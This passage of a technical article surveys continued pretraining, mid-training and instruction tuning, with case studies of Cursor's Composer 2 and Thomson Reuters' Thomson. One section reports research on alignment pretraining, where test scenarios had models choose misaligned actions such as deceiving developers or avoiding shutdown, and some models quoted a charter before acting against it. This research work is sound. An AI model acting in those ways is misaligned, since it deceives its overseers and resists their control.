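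Continued pretraining took 300 billion tokens in the English case, compared with 600 billion for training from scratch, and 200 billion instead of 500 billion in the German case. These figures exclude the tokens used to train the existing model. The English result also held for a model with about 10 billion weights, where continued pretraining with 5% replay gave an average loss of 1.89, compared with 1.87 for training from scratch.

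Benchmarks provide little additional evidence at this scale. The small models had similar average scores on English tasks in the English run and scored near chance on most German tasks. Only one German benchmark, a test of common-sense sentence completion, separated the models. The score on that test rose from 27.09 to 31.04 with 25% replay.

Other teams have replayed more old text. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 50-billion-token run with 60% old text, and put the share in DeepSeek's run at 30%. They recommend trying several proportions of old text in short runs while tracking the loss on both old and new text, because the differences appear early.

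### Predicting the right mixture

Trial runs need more compute as models grow, so several groups have looked for formulas that predict the best data mixture. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) fits a formula that predicts the loss on a chosen domain from the mixture, the model size and the number of tokens. A few small runs were enough to find good mixtures for much larger models. The study covered pretraining from scratch and assumed unlimited text in every domain, but the specialist text that companies want to add is usually limited.

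When domain text is scarce, giving it a larger share of training means repeating it more. If the domain corpus has T tokens, the whole run has D tokens and the domain's share is h, the model reads the corpus r = hD/T times. With 1 billion tokens of German and a budget of 20 billion, a 25% share means five passes and a 50% share means ten. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) includes this repetition in its scaling law and solves for the best share. An alternative formula that treated all tokens as interchangeable failed completely.

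Too many passes do harm. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) splits the loss on unseen domain text into the training loss, which falls as training goes on, and the gap between training and test loss, which grows. In simplified form,

L(n) = An⁻ᵃ + Bnᵇ

where n is the amount of training and the other letters are positive constants fitted to pilot runs. The first term dominates early and the second late, so the loss falls and then rises, with its lowest point where nᵃ⁺ᵇ = aA/(bB). The constants depend on the share of domain text, so each mixture has its own best stopping point. For continued pretraining in particular, the same paper cites work by Que and colleagues from 2024, whose formula predicts the best ratio of general to domain text from the size of the model and the data budget.

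These results are a reason not to copy another team's ratio. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), which reviews this literature, notes that the best ratio can change with model size, training budget and the reuse of limited data.

Replay may also help the model learn the new material. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), mixing general text into the second stage of training lowered the loss on the target data. The benefit was equivalent to having 1.87 times as much instruction data, 1.49 times as much mathematics or 1.09 times as much code. Ibrahim and colleagues instead found that loss on the new text rose slightly as replay increased. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Ibrahim and colleagues replaced some of the new text with old text, while the 2026 experiments kept all the target data and shortened the first stage to make room for replay.

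### Composer 2

By 2026, companies were applying continued pretraining to models with hundreds of billions of weights. That March, Cursor released Composer 2, which it built from Kimi K2.5, a model that has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor chose Kimi K2.5. Cursor gave three open models questions about software libraries that its earlier models had needed to look up. Kimi K2.5 answered 83.2% of them, GLM-5 79.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 68.9%.

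DeepSeek V3.2 was better at predicting Cursor's private code, with a total loss of 11.75 million against Kimi's 13.81 million. Cursor still chose Kimi, partly because it ran efficiently on the company's systems. Cursor ignored scores on agent tasks, in which a model edits files and runs commands by itself, because reinforcement learning can change those scores drastically.

Most of the continued pretraining used sequences of 32,000 tokens, and a shorter phase extended them to 256,000. The loss on Cursor's own code fell log-linearly, by roughly the same amount each time the training doubled.

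Cursor then tested whether a lower loss at this stage leads to a better agent. It gave copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a small, medium or large amount of continued pretraining. Each copy then went through the same short SFT and the same reinforcement learning. The copies with lower loss after SFT earned higher rewards. In Cursor's announcement, *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes better base knowledge as "reliably translating into a better agent".

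Three checkpoints of one smaller model are limited evidence for "reliably." Longer training could also have helped in ways that merely correlate with the loss. Within these limits the design is sound, because only the amount of continued pretraining varied. It also bears on the dispute about elicitation, because if reinforcement learning could bring out the same ability from any starting point, the extra pretraining should have made no difference.

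We can't tell from the final scores how much of the improvement came from continued pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning. On CursorBench, which Cursor built from its engineers' own coding sessions, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. Cursor ran reinforcement learning in the same software environment as this test, which presumably helped. On Terminal-Bench, a public set of command-line tasks, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, it rose from 65.1 to 73.7 in Cursor's tests, but Kimi's developers report 73.0 for Kimi K2.5.

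### Thomson

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax software and owns the Reuters news agency, released its model Thomson in August 2026. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026), which draws on an interview with the company's chief technology officer, Joel Hron, reports that the company first tried lighter methods, using commercial models and simple LoRA finetuning. Performance on the target tasks improved, but other abilities deteriorated, evidently too much for the company even though LoRA causes less forgetting than full finetuning.

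Lorica also describes the limits of retrieval, which looks up documents and puts them in the prompt. The software company C3 AI has an internal programming system that does not appear in public text. With retrieval alone, models passed 11% of its coding tests. Adding agents and tools raised the pass rate to about 60%, but each response took around two minutes.

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) is the company's account of the training. The larger of two versions started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from Alibaba that had already been post-trained. The team first changed how the model answers politically contested questions, producing an intermediate model called Snowdon. Continued pretraining came next, followed by two stages of preference training and two of reinforcement learning. The team left out a separate SFT stage because it had found that SFT quickly damaged general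 abilities, even with a broad data mixture that included replay.

For continued pretraining, the team and its partner DatologyAI cut a pool of more than 19 trillion tokens down to 200 billion. About a third was the company's own documents, a third was synthetic text that rephrased them, and a third was general replay data. In trials on small models, replacing a public replay set with a curated one raised coding scores by 5.4 points on average.

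A third is more replay than Ibrahim and colleagues needed even for German, and it was not enough. Training an already post-trained model on documents wears away its post-training especially fast. The team therefore averaged the weights from before and after continued pretraining:

W = λW_after + (1 − λ)W_before

A λ of 0.3 keeps 30% of each change. To find a good setting, the team varied the learning rate, the number of tokens (from 20 to 200 billion) and λ, then gave every merged model the same amount of post-training. Long training at a high learning rate, followed by a merge that kept a smaller part of the change, gave the best results on both legal and general tests.

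The team tried gentler training on the same data, using LoRA, lower learning rates or shorter runs. Each reduced the forgetting but weakened the learning about as much, and after post-training none of these models beat one that had skipped continued pretraining. A strong run with merging did beat that model on both kinds of test. This is the most direct evidence in either company's account that continued pretraining adds something that later stages do not, though it comes from the developer's own tests.

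The published scores cover the whole pipeline. The company ran all of the tests below, and higher is better.

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal average | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 |
| Harvey's legal agent tasks | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |
| Tax average | 81.9 | 79.3 | 85.1 |
| General average | 73.5 | 75.3 | 76.7 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Short factual questions | 54.1 | 49.9 | 54.4 |
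| Terminal-Bench | 54.0 | 47.7 | 48.3 |

The legal and tax gains are substantial, and they appear only after the Snowdon stage. Chen and colleagues also report an unexpected improvement on tasks outside the model's specialty, but most of it comes from the long-document tests. Without them, the general average rises by only about 0.9 points. Snowdon already had nearly all of the long-document gain after a change that took about 210 processor-hours. That seems too little to teach such a skill, so Qwen's low score may be partly due to how the test was run. The drop on Terminal-Bench also first appeared at the Snowdon stage, so continued pretraining did not cause it.

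The score on short factual questions rose by 4.5 points after Snowdon, but the final score was almost exactly the same as Qwen's starting score. These questions test general knowledge, so they are a poor measure of how many legal facts the model learned.

In a blind comparison on 3,035 tasks, legal experts preferred Thomson to each of five OpenAI and Anthropic models in 53% to 62% of cases. Thomson had access to the company's legal databases and news, while the other models had web search. On legal questions, the experts rated the answers about equally sound but found Thomson's more complete. Much of the advantage came from the databases. On legal questions, the experts preferred the full system in 57% of cases and a version without the legal tools in 24%.

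The company puts the processor cost of the larger model's final training run at under $450,000. Continued pretraining used 128 Nvidia B200 processors for just under 12 days, or 41% of the processor-hours, and reinforcement learning took most of the rest. Development as a whole cost about $40 million, including staff, experts and earlier experiments. Thomson has so far trained on less than 10% of the company's content, according to the company's statements in *Thomson Reuters built its own AI model on Alibaba's Qwen* (Constantin, 2026). Hron told Lorica that Thomson handles 5% to 10% of the AI workload in CoCounsel, the company's assistant for professionals, mainly reviewing large sets of documents. Commercial models and smaller ones handle the rest.

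## Why is task data now mixed into late pretraining?

Cursor and Thomson Reuters both started from models that other companies had already finished. A developer that trains its own model can add specialised data before pretraining ends, and many now do. They hope that SFT and reinforcement learning will then need to change the model less, because it has already trained on similar data.

*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), a study from IBM Research, used a mid-training mixture of filtered web pages, mathematical pages, code, chat logs and worked solutions to problems in mathematics, programming and science. Two of the datasets have "Post-Training" and "SFT" in their names. The chats were written as ordinary text, with "User:" or "Assistant:" before each turn, which avoids the trouble special chat markers caused in Olmo 3's trial runs.

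Developers usually pick the mixture by trial. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tested four mixtures to improve the weak mathematics and code of its model, Steerling-8B. Each test run started from the end of pretraining and used 10 billion tokens. Only the mixture with extra code improved every benchmark, so the developers used it for the full run of 150 billion tokens.

Mid-training keeps general text in the mixture, unlike the continued pretraining that Gururangan and colleagues did. (With enough replay, the difference disappears.)

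### A controlled comparison

In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Emmy Liu, Graham Neubig and Chenyan Xiong tested what the added data does. They trained Pythia-style models with 70 million to 1 billion weights on 128 billion tokens each. Training began on C4, a large collection of web pages. Partway through, they replaced some of the C4 text with one of five kinds of specialised data, while control models stayed on C4. They then finetuned copies of every model on four small datasets: 5,000 samples of Python code, 7,500 GSM8K problems, LIMA's 1,000 examples and 13,679 science questions.

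The table gives the 1-billion-weight model's loss on unseen examples after SFT, averaged over five runs. Each mixture's share and starting point determine its token count.

| Data added | Share | Specialised tokens | Python | GSM8K | LIMA | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.316 | 1.858 |
| Code | 20% | about 23 billion | 1.888 | 0.927 | 3.315 | 1.873 |
| Mathematics | 12% | about 10 billion | 2.175 | 0.851 | 3.310 | 1.876 |
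| Instructions (FLAN) | 5% | about 2 billion | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.316 | 1.856 |
| General knowledge and dialogue | 20% | about 9 billion | 2.174 | 0.943 | 3.315 | 1.856 |
| Better web pages | 20% | about 9 billion | 2.175 | 0.943 | 3.314 | 1.857 |

Code data helped with code, and mathematics data helped with mathematics. The drop in loss from 2.174 to 1.888 means the typical probability of the right token rose from about 11% to 15%. No other change in the table is larger than 0.02.

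FLAN, the instruction data that came out of Wei and colleagues' work, made almost no difference, even on LIMA. But this was a weak test of instruction data, because FLAN was added about two-thirds of the way through training and supplied a tenth as many tokens as the code. The loss on LIMA is also a poor measure, because it covered the prompts as well as the answers, and a model can start answering requests more reliably without much change in its average loss.

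### Distance and forgetting

Liu and colleagues explain the pattern by how far the SFT data lies from web text. For a mixture M and an SFT dataset T, they define

proximity advantage = prox(M, T) − prox(C4, T)

so a positive value means that the mixture resembles the SFT data more than C4 does. The score prox uses only counts of how often each token occurs:

prox = 0.4 × cosine + 0.3 × Jaccard + 0.3 × Jensen–Shannon similarity

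The cosine compares the two lists of frequencies. The Jaccard index is the share of the combined vocabulary that occurs in both collections. The Jensen–Shannon part measures how hard it is to guess from a single token which collection it came from. For the 70-million-parameter model, proximity advantage and improvement after SFT correlated at 0.87, and the correlation was weaker in larger models.

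Token counts reflect subject and notation well but not order, so they don't show that a question comes before its answer. A mixture that is 95% C4 also has nearly the same counts as C4 alone, so FLAN had little chance of scoring well.

The same paper derives a bound on forgetting. Let J_P be the loss on pretraining text and J_T the loss on the SFT data. SFT starts from weights θ₀ and takes K steps of gradient descent at learning rate η. Suppose J_P is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L_P times the distance the weights move. Then each step satisfies

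J_P(θₖ₊₁) − J_P(θₖ) ≤ −η ∇J_P(θₖ)·∇J_T(θₖ) + ½ L_P η² ‖∇J_T(θₖ)‖²

With a small enough learning rate, each step also lowers J_T by at least ½η‖∇J_T(θₖ)‖². The squared gradients therefore cannot add up to more than 2/η times the total drop in J_T. Adding up all K steps gives

J_P(θ_K) − J_P(θ₀) ≤ −η Σ ∇J_P(θₖ)·∇J_T(θₖ) + L_P η (J_T(θ₀) − J_T*)

The left side of the bound measures forgetting. The sum on the right compares the directions in which the old and new data pull the model. The bound falls when they agree, because their product is positive, and rises when they conflict. In the last term, J_T* is the lowest loss the model could reach on the SFT data, so the bracket is how much the loss can still fall when SFT begins. Mid-training shrinks the bracket by changing θ₀. For example, a model that has already seen code starts SFT on code with a lower J_T.

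The mathematics results fit this account. After SFT on GSM8K, the mid-trained model had a loss of 3.018 on C4, compared with 3.134 for the control. The code results fit less well. The loss on Python fell by 0.286, but the loss on C4 fell only from 3.075 to 3.070. A bound on forgetting gives only the maximum, so it doesn't predict how much will occur.

### Mixing or switching, early or late

Liu and colleagues also tried switching the two smallest models entirely to specialised data. The figures for the 160-million-weight model, again measured after SFT, are typical.

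| Training before SFT | Python | C4, after Python SFT | GSM8K | C4, after GSM8K SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 2.314 | 5.254 | 1.163 | 5.308 |
| Mixed with C4 | 2.134 | 5.079 | 1.114 | 5.230 |
| Full switch | 2.219 | 5.369 | 1.159 | 5.326 |

The full switch to code gave the model about 45 billion tokens of code, roughly twice as many as the mixture did, but produced worse results on both Python and C4. The switch also came much later, after 83 billion tokens instead of 12.6 billion, so this comparison can't separate the effect of mixing from the effect of timing.

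A further experiment separately varied when code was introduced and what share of the data it made up. With an early start, 80% code gave the best results on Python. With a start at 105 billion tokens, 80% did much worse than 10%. A larger share also did not make up for a later start. Results worsened as the start moved from 42 billion tokens (10% code) to 63 billion (20%) and 84 billion (30%), although the later runs contained more code in total.

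Liu and colleagues suggest that a model loses plasticity as training goes on. The learning rate is a simpler explanation for part of this. It followed a cosine curve down to almost zero, so late data changed the weights less. By that formula, the rate was about a third of its peak at 83 billion tokens and a tenth at 105 billion. This wouldn't explain why adding more code gave worse results than adding less when both started at the same late point.

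Runwal and colleagues found that the same mid-training worked best at the latest of three starting points, at least for Granite-4 Micro, an IBM model with 3 billion weights. On MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, the model scored 65.9 and 61.7 after the two earlier starts and 77.4 when mid-training came after the long-context extension. They acknowledge that the extended model may simply have been a better one to start from. All three starts came in the later phases of pretraining, so even the earliest was late by the standards of the smaller study.

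### Seven larger models

PRISM's main experiment used seven base models with 3 to 24 billion weights and gave each about 27 billion tokens of mid-training. The table shows average scores before and after. The science scores are from GPQA-Diamond, a set of expert-level questions with four options each.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 (8B) | 9.0 → 48.8 | 2.1 → 10.6 | 22.6 → 29.1 |
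| Granite-4 Micro (3B) | 26.3 → 43.0 | 1.3 → 8.6 | 21.6 → 34.3 |
| Granite-4-H Micro (3B) | 13.3 → 46.6 | 0.7 → 11.8 | 20.9 → 32.7 |
| Nemotron-H (8B) | 18.0 → 39.5 | 2.4 → 11.8 | 4.2 → 32.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 → 41.3 | 0.1 → 9.8 | 26.9 → 24.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 2.2 → 36.4 | 0.0 → 5.8 | 20.2 → 21.0 |
| Mistral-Small (24B) | 9.5 → 47.0 | 0.2 → 10.1 | 22.6 → 22.1 |

Mathematics and code scores improved for every model. On the science questions, three of the models stayed at about 25, the score expected from guessing. Nemotron-H's starting score of 4.2 is far below chance, which suggests that it mostly failed to give an answer the scoring software could read. Some of its gain must come from learning the answer format.

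As in the smaller study, the subject of the data mattered. Granite-3.3 scored 2.8 on code after training on a mixture with mathematics alone and 10.7 when the mixture also included code. Adding science data raised its science score from 19.0 to 29.1.

Mid-training also lowered some scores. Granite-3.3 lost about five points on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Its score on finding information in texts of 128,000 tokens fell from 59.1 to 6.5, because the training sequences were only 8,192 tokens long. Averaging the mid-trained weights with the base model's (85% to 15%) and then training briefly on long texts raised that score to 42.2.

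The larger gains came in reinforcement learning. When Runwal and colleagues applied it directly to base models, scores on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, stayed near zero for three of the four models they tried. After mid-training, the same reinforcement learning procedure improved scores on nearly every benchmark. The choice of mid-training data also affected the results after reinforcement learning. With identical reinforcement learning data, Granite-3.3 scored 52.9 on science if its mid-training had included science and 35.5 if it had not. Varying the reinforcement learning data changed the overall average by less than two points in most cases.

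A separate test followed three models through all the stages on 200 MATH500 problems, with eight attempts at each. The lengths are medians.

| Model | Base | After mid-training | After reinforcement learning | Answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | 16.9% | 75.5% | 79.5% | 120 → 2,254 → 1,700 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2.6% | 43.1% | 64.6% | 158 → 1,052 → 1,188 |
| Nemotron-H | 66.6% | 61.6% | 83.0% | 452 → 1,928 → 1,780 |

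Nemotron-H appears to get slightly worse with mid-training in this test, which used a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning and cut answers off at 7,680 tokens. In the main benchmark results, its MATH500 score rises from 49.5 to 76.6. Differences in set-up can evidently turn a large gain into a small loss, which is a reason to be cautious about any single before-and-after figure for a base model.

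Mid-training changed the weights far more than reinforcement learning did. In Granite-3.3, about 91% of the weights moved by more than 1% of their value during mid-training, compared with about 4% during reinforcement learning. The overall change, ‖W_new − W_old‖ / ‖W_old‖, was 0.175 for mid-training and 0.0003 for reinforcement learning. Part of this difference is probably due to learning rates, which developers set much lower for reinforcement learning (in Olmo 3, 210 times lower than for mid-training). The size of a change is also a poor measure of its value. Adding science data barely affected the distance (0.175 instead of 0.177) but moved the weights in a substantially different direction.

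Both studies found that mid-training helps most with the subjects it covers. Liu and colleagues measured loss after SFT in small models and compared them with controls trained on the same number of tokens. Runwal and colleagues counted correct answers from much larger models and used base models with no extra training as the comparison. The gains they found could therefore come from the worked solutions, the mathematical web pages or further training in general. They also went straight from mid-training to reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how mid-training compares with SFT on the same solutions.

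### Base models that have already seen the tasks

A released base model has often been through mid-training, which may have included much of what people expect instruction tuning to add. According to *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026), Olmo 3's mid-training included instruction data and written-out reasoning, and Nvidia put SFT-style examples into the pretraining of Nemotron 3 Nano. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained their base models on 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions during mid-training to teach them the test format.

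Even a small share of task data can affect how a base model performs. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) looks at SmolLM3-3B, for which worked reasoning made up 0.55% of training tokens. In training runs that imitated its data, models solved 5.4% of MATH500 problems with no cue and 19.3% when the text after the problem began with "Okay", a common opening in the reasoning examples. When the researchers changed openings in the training data to "Chicken", using that word as the cue raised the score from 1.1% to 11.7%. The cues worked because of reasoning examples that developers had put in the training data, but a user who found one might conclude that the model had learned to reason from ordinary text.

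This affects how to read comparisons between base and instruct models. Suppose that IBM had released the mid-trained Granite-3.3 as its base model. Anyone who compared it with the final version would have seen MATH500 rise from 75.5% to 79.5% and concluded that later training added little. The 58.6 points before that would have counted as pretraining, though they came after training on a mixture full of worked solutions. A base–instruct comparison therefore understates what task data taught whenever the base model has already had some. (The base models that Runwal and colleagues started from may have had some as well.)

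A separate question is whether mid-training teaches a model new abilities or elicits ones it already has. Granite-3.3's typical answer grew from 120 tokens to 2,254, and some of its gain may come from a habit of writing out the steps. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that on agent tasks in software, 500 billion tokens of mid-training raised scores on every benchmark, both for a single attempt and for the best of several. This is evidence of more than a habit, because the best-of-several score should have changed much less if training had only made the model more reliable.

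An earlier experiment in that paper shows how much the task examples contributed. Two copies of one base model went through mid-training on 100 billion tokens, one with records of agents at work and one without, followed by identical SFT. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the base model with no mid-training scored 59.7 after SFT, the copy without agent records scored 60.5, and the copy with them scored 63.5. On Terminal-Bench, the copy with agent records scored 6.6 points higher than the copy without them, mostly because the latter fell 4.4 points below the base model.

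### Documents about how AI systems behave

Some developers also use this stage to influence how the finished assistant behaves. Before they train the model to act as an assistant, they train it on articles, stories or papers that describe AI systems behaving well. Researchers call this alignment pretraining or alignment midtraining, where alignment means that a model's aims and behavior match what people intend.

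Tice and colleagues trained four models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each. For two of them, about 1% of the data was synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well or badly. The team trained the third on ordinary data and the fourth on data with most discussion of AI removed. They tested the models on scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown.

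| Base model | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents of bad conduct | 51% | 40% |
| Documents of good conduct | 9% | 6% |

The first column is an easy test, because each question had around 2,800 training documents on similar scenarios. The second column is better evidence, and the good documents worked just as well there. The effect also persisted after SFT and preference training. Even when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good conduct.

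Timing made little difference in this study. The finished model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time when 500 million tokens of good documents were added after mid-training, and 13.2% of the time when ten times as many were spread over the whole of training. The documents lowered general benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points. In the test, small models only picked between two written options, which is very different from observing what an agent does.

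In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a trial of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. Copies trained on 340 million tokens of good or bad documents, and a copy trained on neither, then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. On the multiple-choice questions, the three came out in the expected order, with smaller gaps. In realistic chats, the copies trained on good and bad documents did similarly, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. In agentic tests, all three had about the same average score. One possible explanation is that documents of either kind make the subject of AI misconduct more prominent to the model, which then learns good conduct more easily in later training.

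In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found that timing does matter for values. They inserted short first-person comments, based on a written constitution, into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. One model with 3 billion weights was trained on the comments throughout its 500 billion tokens. Another was trained on the same comments only in mid-training, when the documents were repeated and the loss was computed only on the comments. Both models went through the same SFT.

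Mid-training made the model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers, but it did not change how the model ranked values such as truthfulness or improve its choices in moral dilemmas unlike the training data. On those dilemmas, a model trained on the comments from the start scored 19 points higher than the mid-trained one. The gap was only about 4 points for a smaller model trained on 100 billion tokens, so small experiments may not reveal it. Late training may have worked so well for Tice and colleagues because their questions were closer to their documents.

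Later training can also override the documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading runs. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter that shares work out fairly and never mentions cost, and others on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. They then instruction-tuned all the models and finetuned them on 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same choice. A model with 110 billion weights, trained on 190 million tokens of charter documents, followed the charter 90% of the time when the principles conflicted. Replacing 164 (2%) of the finetuning examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut that to 13%.

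Models learned rules only weakly when the rules appeared in the documents but not in the finetuning examples. In another run, the examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. Models learned those five fully from the examples, with or without the documents. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in one with 27 billion weights. The gains shrank when the team replaced documents that showed these two clauses in action with documents that described them.

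Other 2026 studies are more encouraging. Baines and colleagues cite two. In the first, Li and colleagues describe "model spec midtraining", which trains a model on documents about the rules it should follow and can shape what it later learns from examples. In the second, from Anthropic, training on documents about Claude's constitution improved conduct in new agentic tests, and the effect could survive reinforcement learning. In the trials Baines and colleagues ran themselves, reinforcement learning largely removed the effect on conduct but left the knowledge in place. Models that reasoned before choosing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew.

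## What does instruction tuning add?

Base models often continue a request instead of answering it. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) measured how much this can lower a model's score. They gave GPT-3 written definitions of 119 language tasks, without worked examples, and scored the output by ROUGE-L, which rewards word sequences shared with a reference answer and penalizes extra text. GPT-3 scored 6.8 out of 100. Most of its output was irrelevant or repetitive, and it kept going after the answer should have ended. T5-LM, a base model one-sixteenth the size, scored 25.7, so GPT-3's low score probably reflects its failure to stop as much as any lack of ability.

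*Better Language Models Without Massive Compute* (Wei and Tay, 2022) reports that Google's PaLM sometimes repeated the question instead of answering it. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 what a list in a short program was for, it answered about half the time. In the attempt they printed, it wrote four multiple-choice options instead of an answer.

Base models also tend to ignore stated limits and have no fixed role. Contractors found that InstructGPT followed limits such as a two-paragraph maximum more often than GPT-3 did, and that its replies were more suitable for a customer assistant. On tasks where every fact should come from the supplied text, GPT-3 made up information 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%.

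### Requests of a new kind

Instruction tuning is meant to help a model handle kinds of request that were not in its training data. To test this, Wei and colleagues (2021) sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters by task type, then held out one cluster at a time from training, along with closely related datasets. For example, when they tested natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another, they also left out the paraphrase datasets. They called the tuned model FLAN.

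Without worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, although GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and FLAN 137 billion. FLAN also beat GPT-3 on 10 datasets when only GPT-3 was given worked examples. But GPT-3 had different pretraining, so a fairer comparison is with FLAN's own base model, which Wei and colleagues tested with the prompts written for GPT-3. Instruction tuning improved the results on most datasets. It helped much less with tasks already phrased as unfinished sentences, which a base model can do without being trained to follow instructions. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven such tasks.

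Wei and colleagues then varied the recipe. As they raised the number of training clusters from one to seven, the average score on three held-out clusters kept rising, except when they added sentiment analysis. They also trained models on the same tasks without instructions, either with bare inputs or with only the name of the dataset in front. Both did much worse on unseen tasks, so practice on many tasks does not explain the whole gain. (The model trained on bare inputs had a further handicap, since it first met instructions in the test.)

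Instruction tuning improved performance on unseen tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion weights, but reduced it for models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning roughly 40 tasks had used up the smaller models' capacity.

A second experiment, published a month later, casts doubt on that explanation. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) trained T0, a model with 11 billion weights, and held out four types of task at once. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. T0 or a version trained on more datasets also beat Google's plain language models on 13 of 14 more unusual tasks, such as logic grid puzzles. Even a version with 3 billion weights improved on its base model.

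Sanh and colleagues give two possible reasons for the difference. T0's base model had first learned to fill in masked text, which may be a better preparation, and T0's prompts, written by 36 volunteers, were more varied. For example, one prompt for a dataset of paired questions presents the user as a Quora administrator who wants to know whether to merge two posts.

Training on varied prompts also made the model less sensitive to wording. One prompt per dataset was enough for a substantial gain on unseen tasks. With an average of 5.7 prompts per dataset, the median score rose on 8 of the 11 datasets, and the spread between wordings narrowed on 7. GPT-3 was much more sensitive to wording. When Sanh and colleagues gave it ten wordings of one inference task, one scored 58.8% and the other nine had a median of 53%, close to guessing.

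Instructions can also get in the way. On HellaSwag, the sentence completion test, T0's median score was 33.65% with instructions and 57.93% without them.

### From 62 tasks to 1,800

In 2022, Hyung Won Chung and colleagues at Google applied instruction tuning to PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, using more than 1,800 tasks. Some of the examples included written-out reasoning. Wei and Tay report that the tuning used 0.2% as much compute as pretraining, and that larger models and more tasks both raised scores on unseen tasks.

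In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of the number of tasks more closely. They finetuned T5 models of several sizes on random subsets of the same collection, from 8 tasks up to all of them. On unseen tasks, each doubling of the number of tasks raised scores by roughly the same amount, and all but the smallest model did best with the full set. On tasks in the training data, scores peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though they declined less in larger models.

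Instruction tuning differs from single-task SFT in how many tasks are worth adding. When a developer needs a model for one known job, each extra task beyond a certain point slightly lowers performance on that job, but when the developer can't predict what users will ask, extra tasks keep helping. The two methods also work well together. Longpre and colleagues found that an instruction-tuned T5 learned a single new task faster than plain T5 and reached a higher score.

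The number of tasks in a collection is only a rough guide to its value. Longpre and colleagues finetuned the same 3-billion-weight model separately on several collections and tested each version on MMLU. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and guessing scores about 25%.

| Training collection | Tasks | MMLU, no worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Super-Natural Instructions | 1,613 | 35.6 |
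| FLAN, 2021 | 62 | 41.4 |
| Flan, 2022 | 1,836 | 50.3 |
| Flan, 2022, without inverted tasks | not stated | 41.7 |
| Flan, 2022, without balancing of sources | 1,836 | 45.4 |

Training on Super-Natural Instructions produced a lower score than training on the first FLAN collection, even though it had 26 times as many tasks by its own count. Inverted tasks swap input and output, so a set of questions and answers can also train a model to write a question that fits a given answer. Leaving these tasks out lowered the score by 8.6 points. Mixing prompt formats also helped. Including worked examples in as few as 5% of the training prompts improved the model's performance on prompts without examples.

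### InstructGPT

Academic datasets consist mostly of tasks that a program can grade, but people use assistants mostly for other things. Ouyang and colleagues found that open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts from OpenAI's customers, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. For SFT, they used about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some from the contractors who wrote the answers, and trained the model on them for 16 passes. The loss on unseen examples started rising after the first pass, but people's ratings of the answers kept improving.

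The name InstructGPT usually refers to the model after reinforcement learning, so its results overstate the effect of SFT. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors compare outputs from each stage. The model after reinforcement learning ranked first, followed by the SFT model, GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prefix, and plain GPT-3. The contractors preferred the final model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, to prefixed GPT-3 in 71%, and to the SFT model in 73%.

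The last two figures are so close that SFT may have been only slightly better than a good prefix, at least in the contractors' eyes. Reinforcement learning added a good deal more. It also used more computation: training the final model took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 4.9 for the SFT model and 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations per second.)

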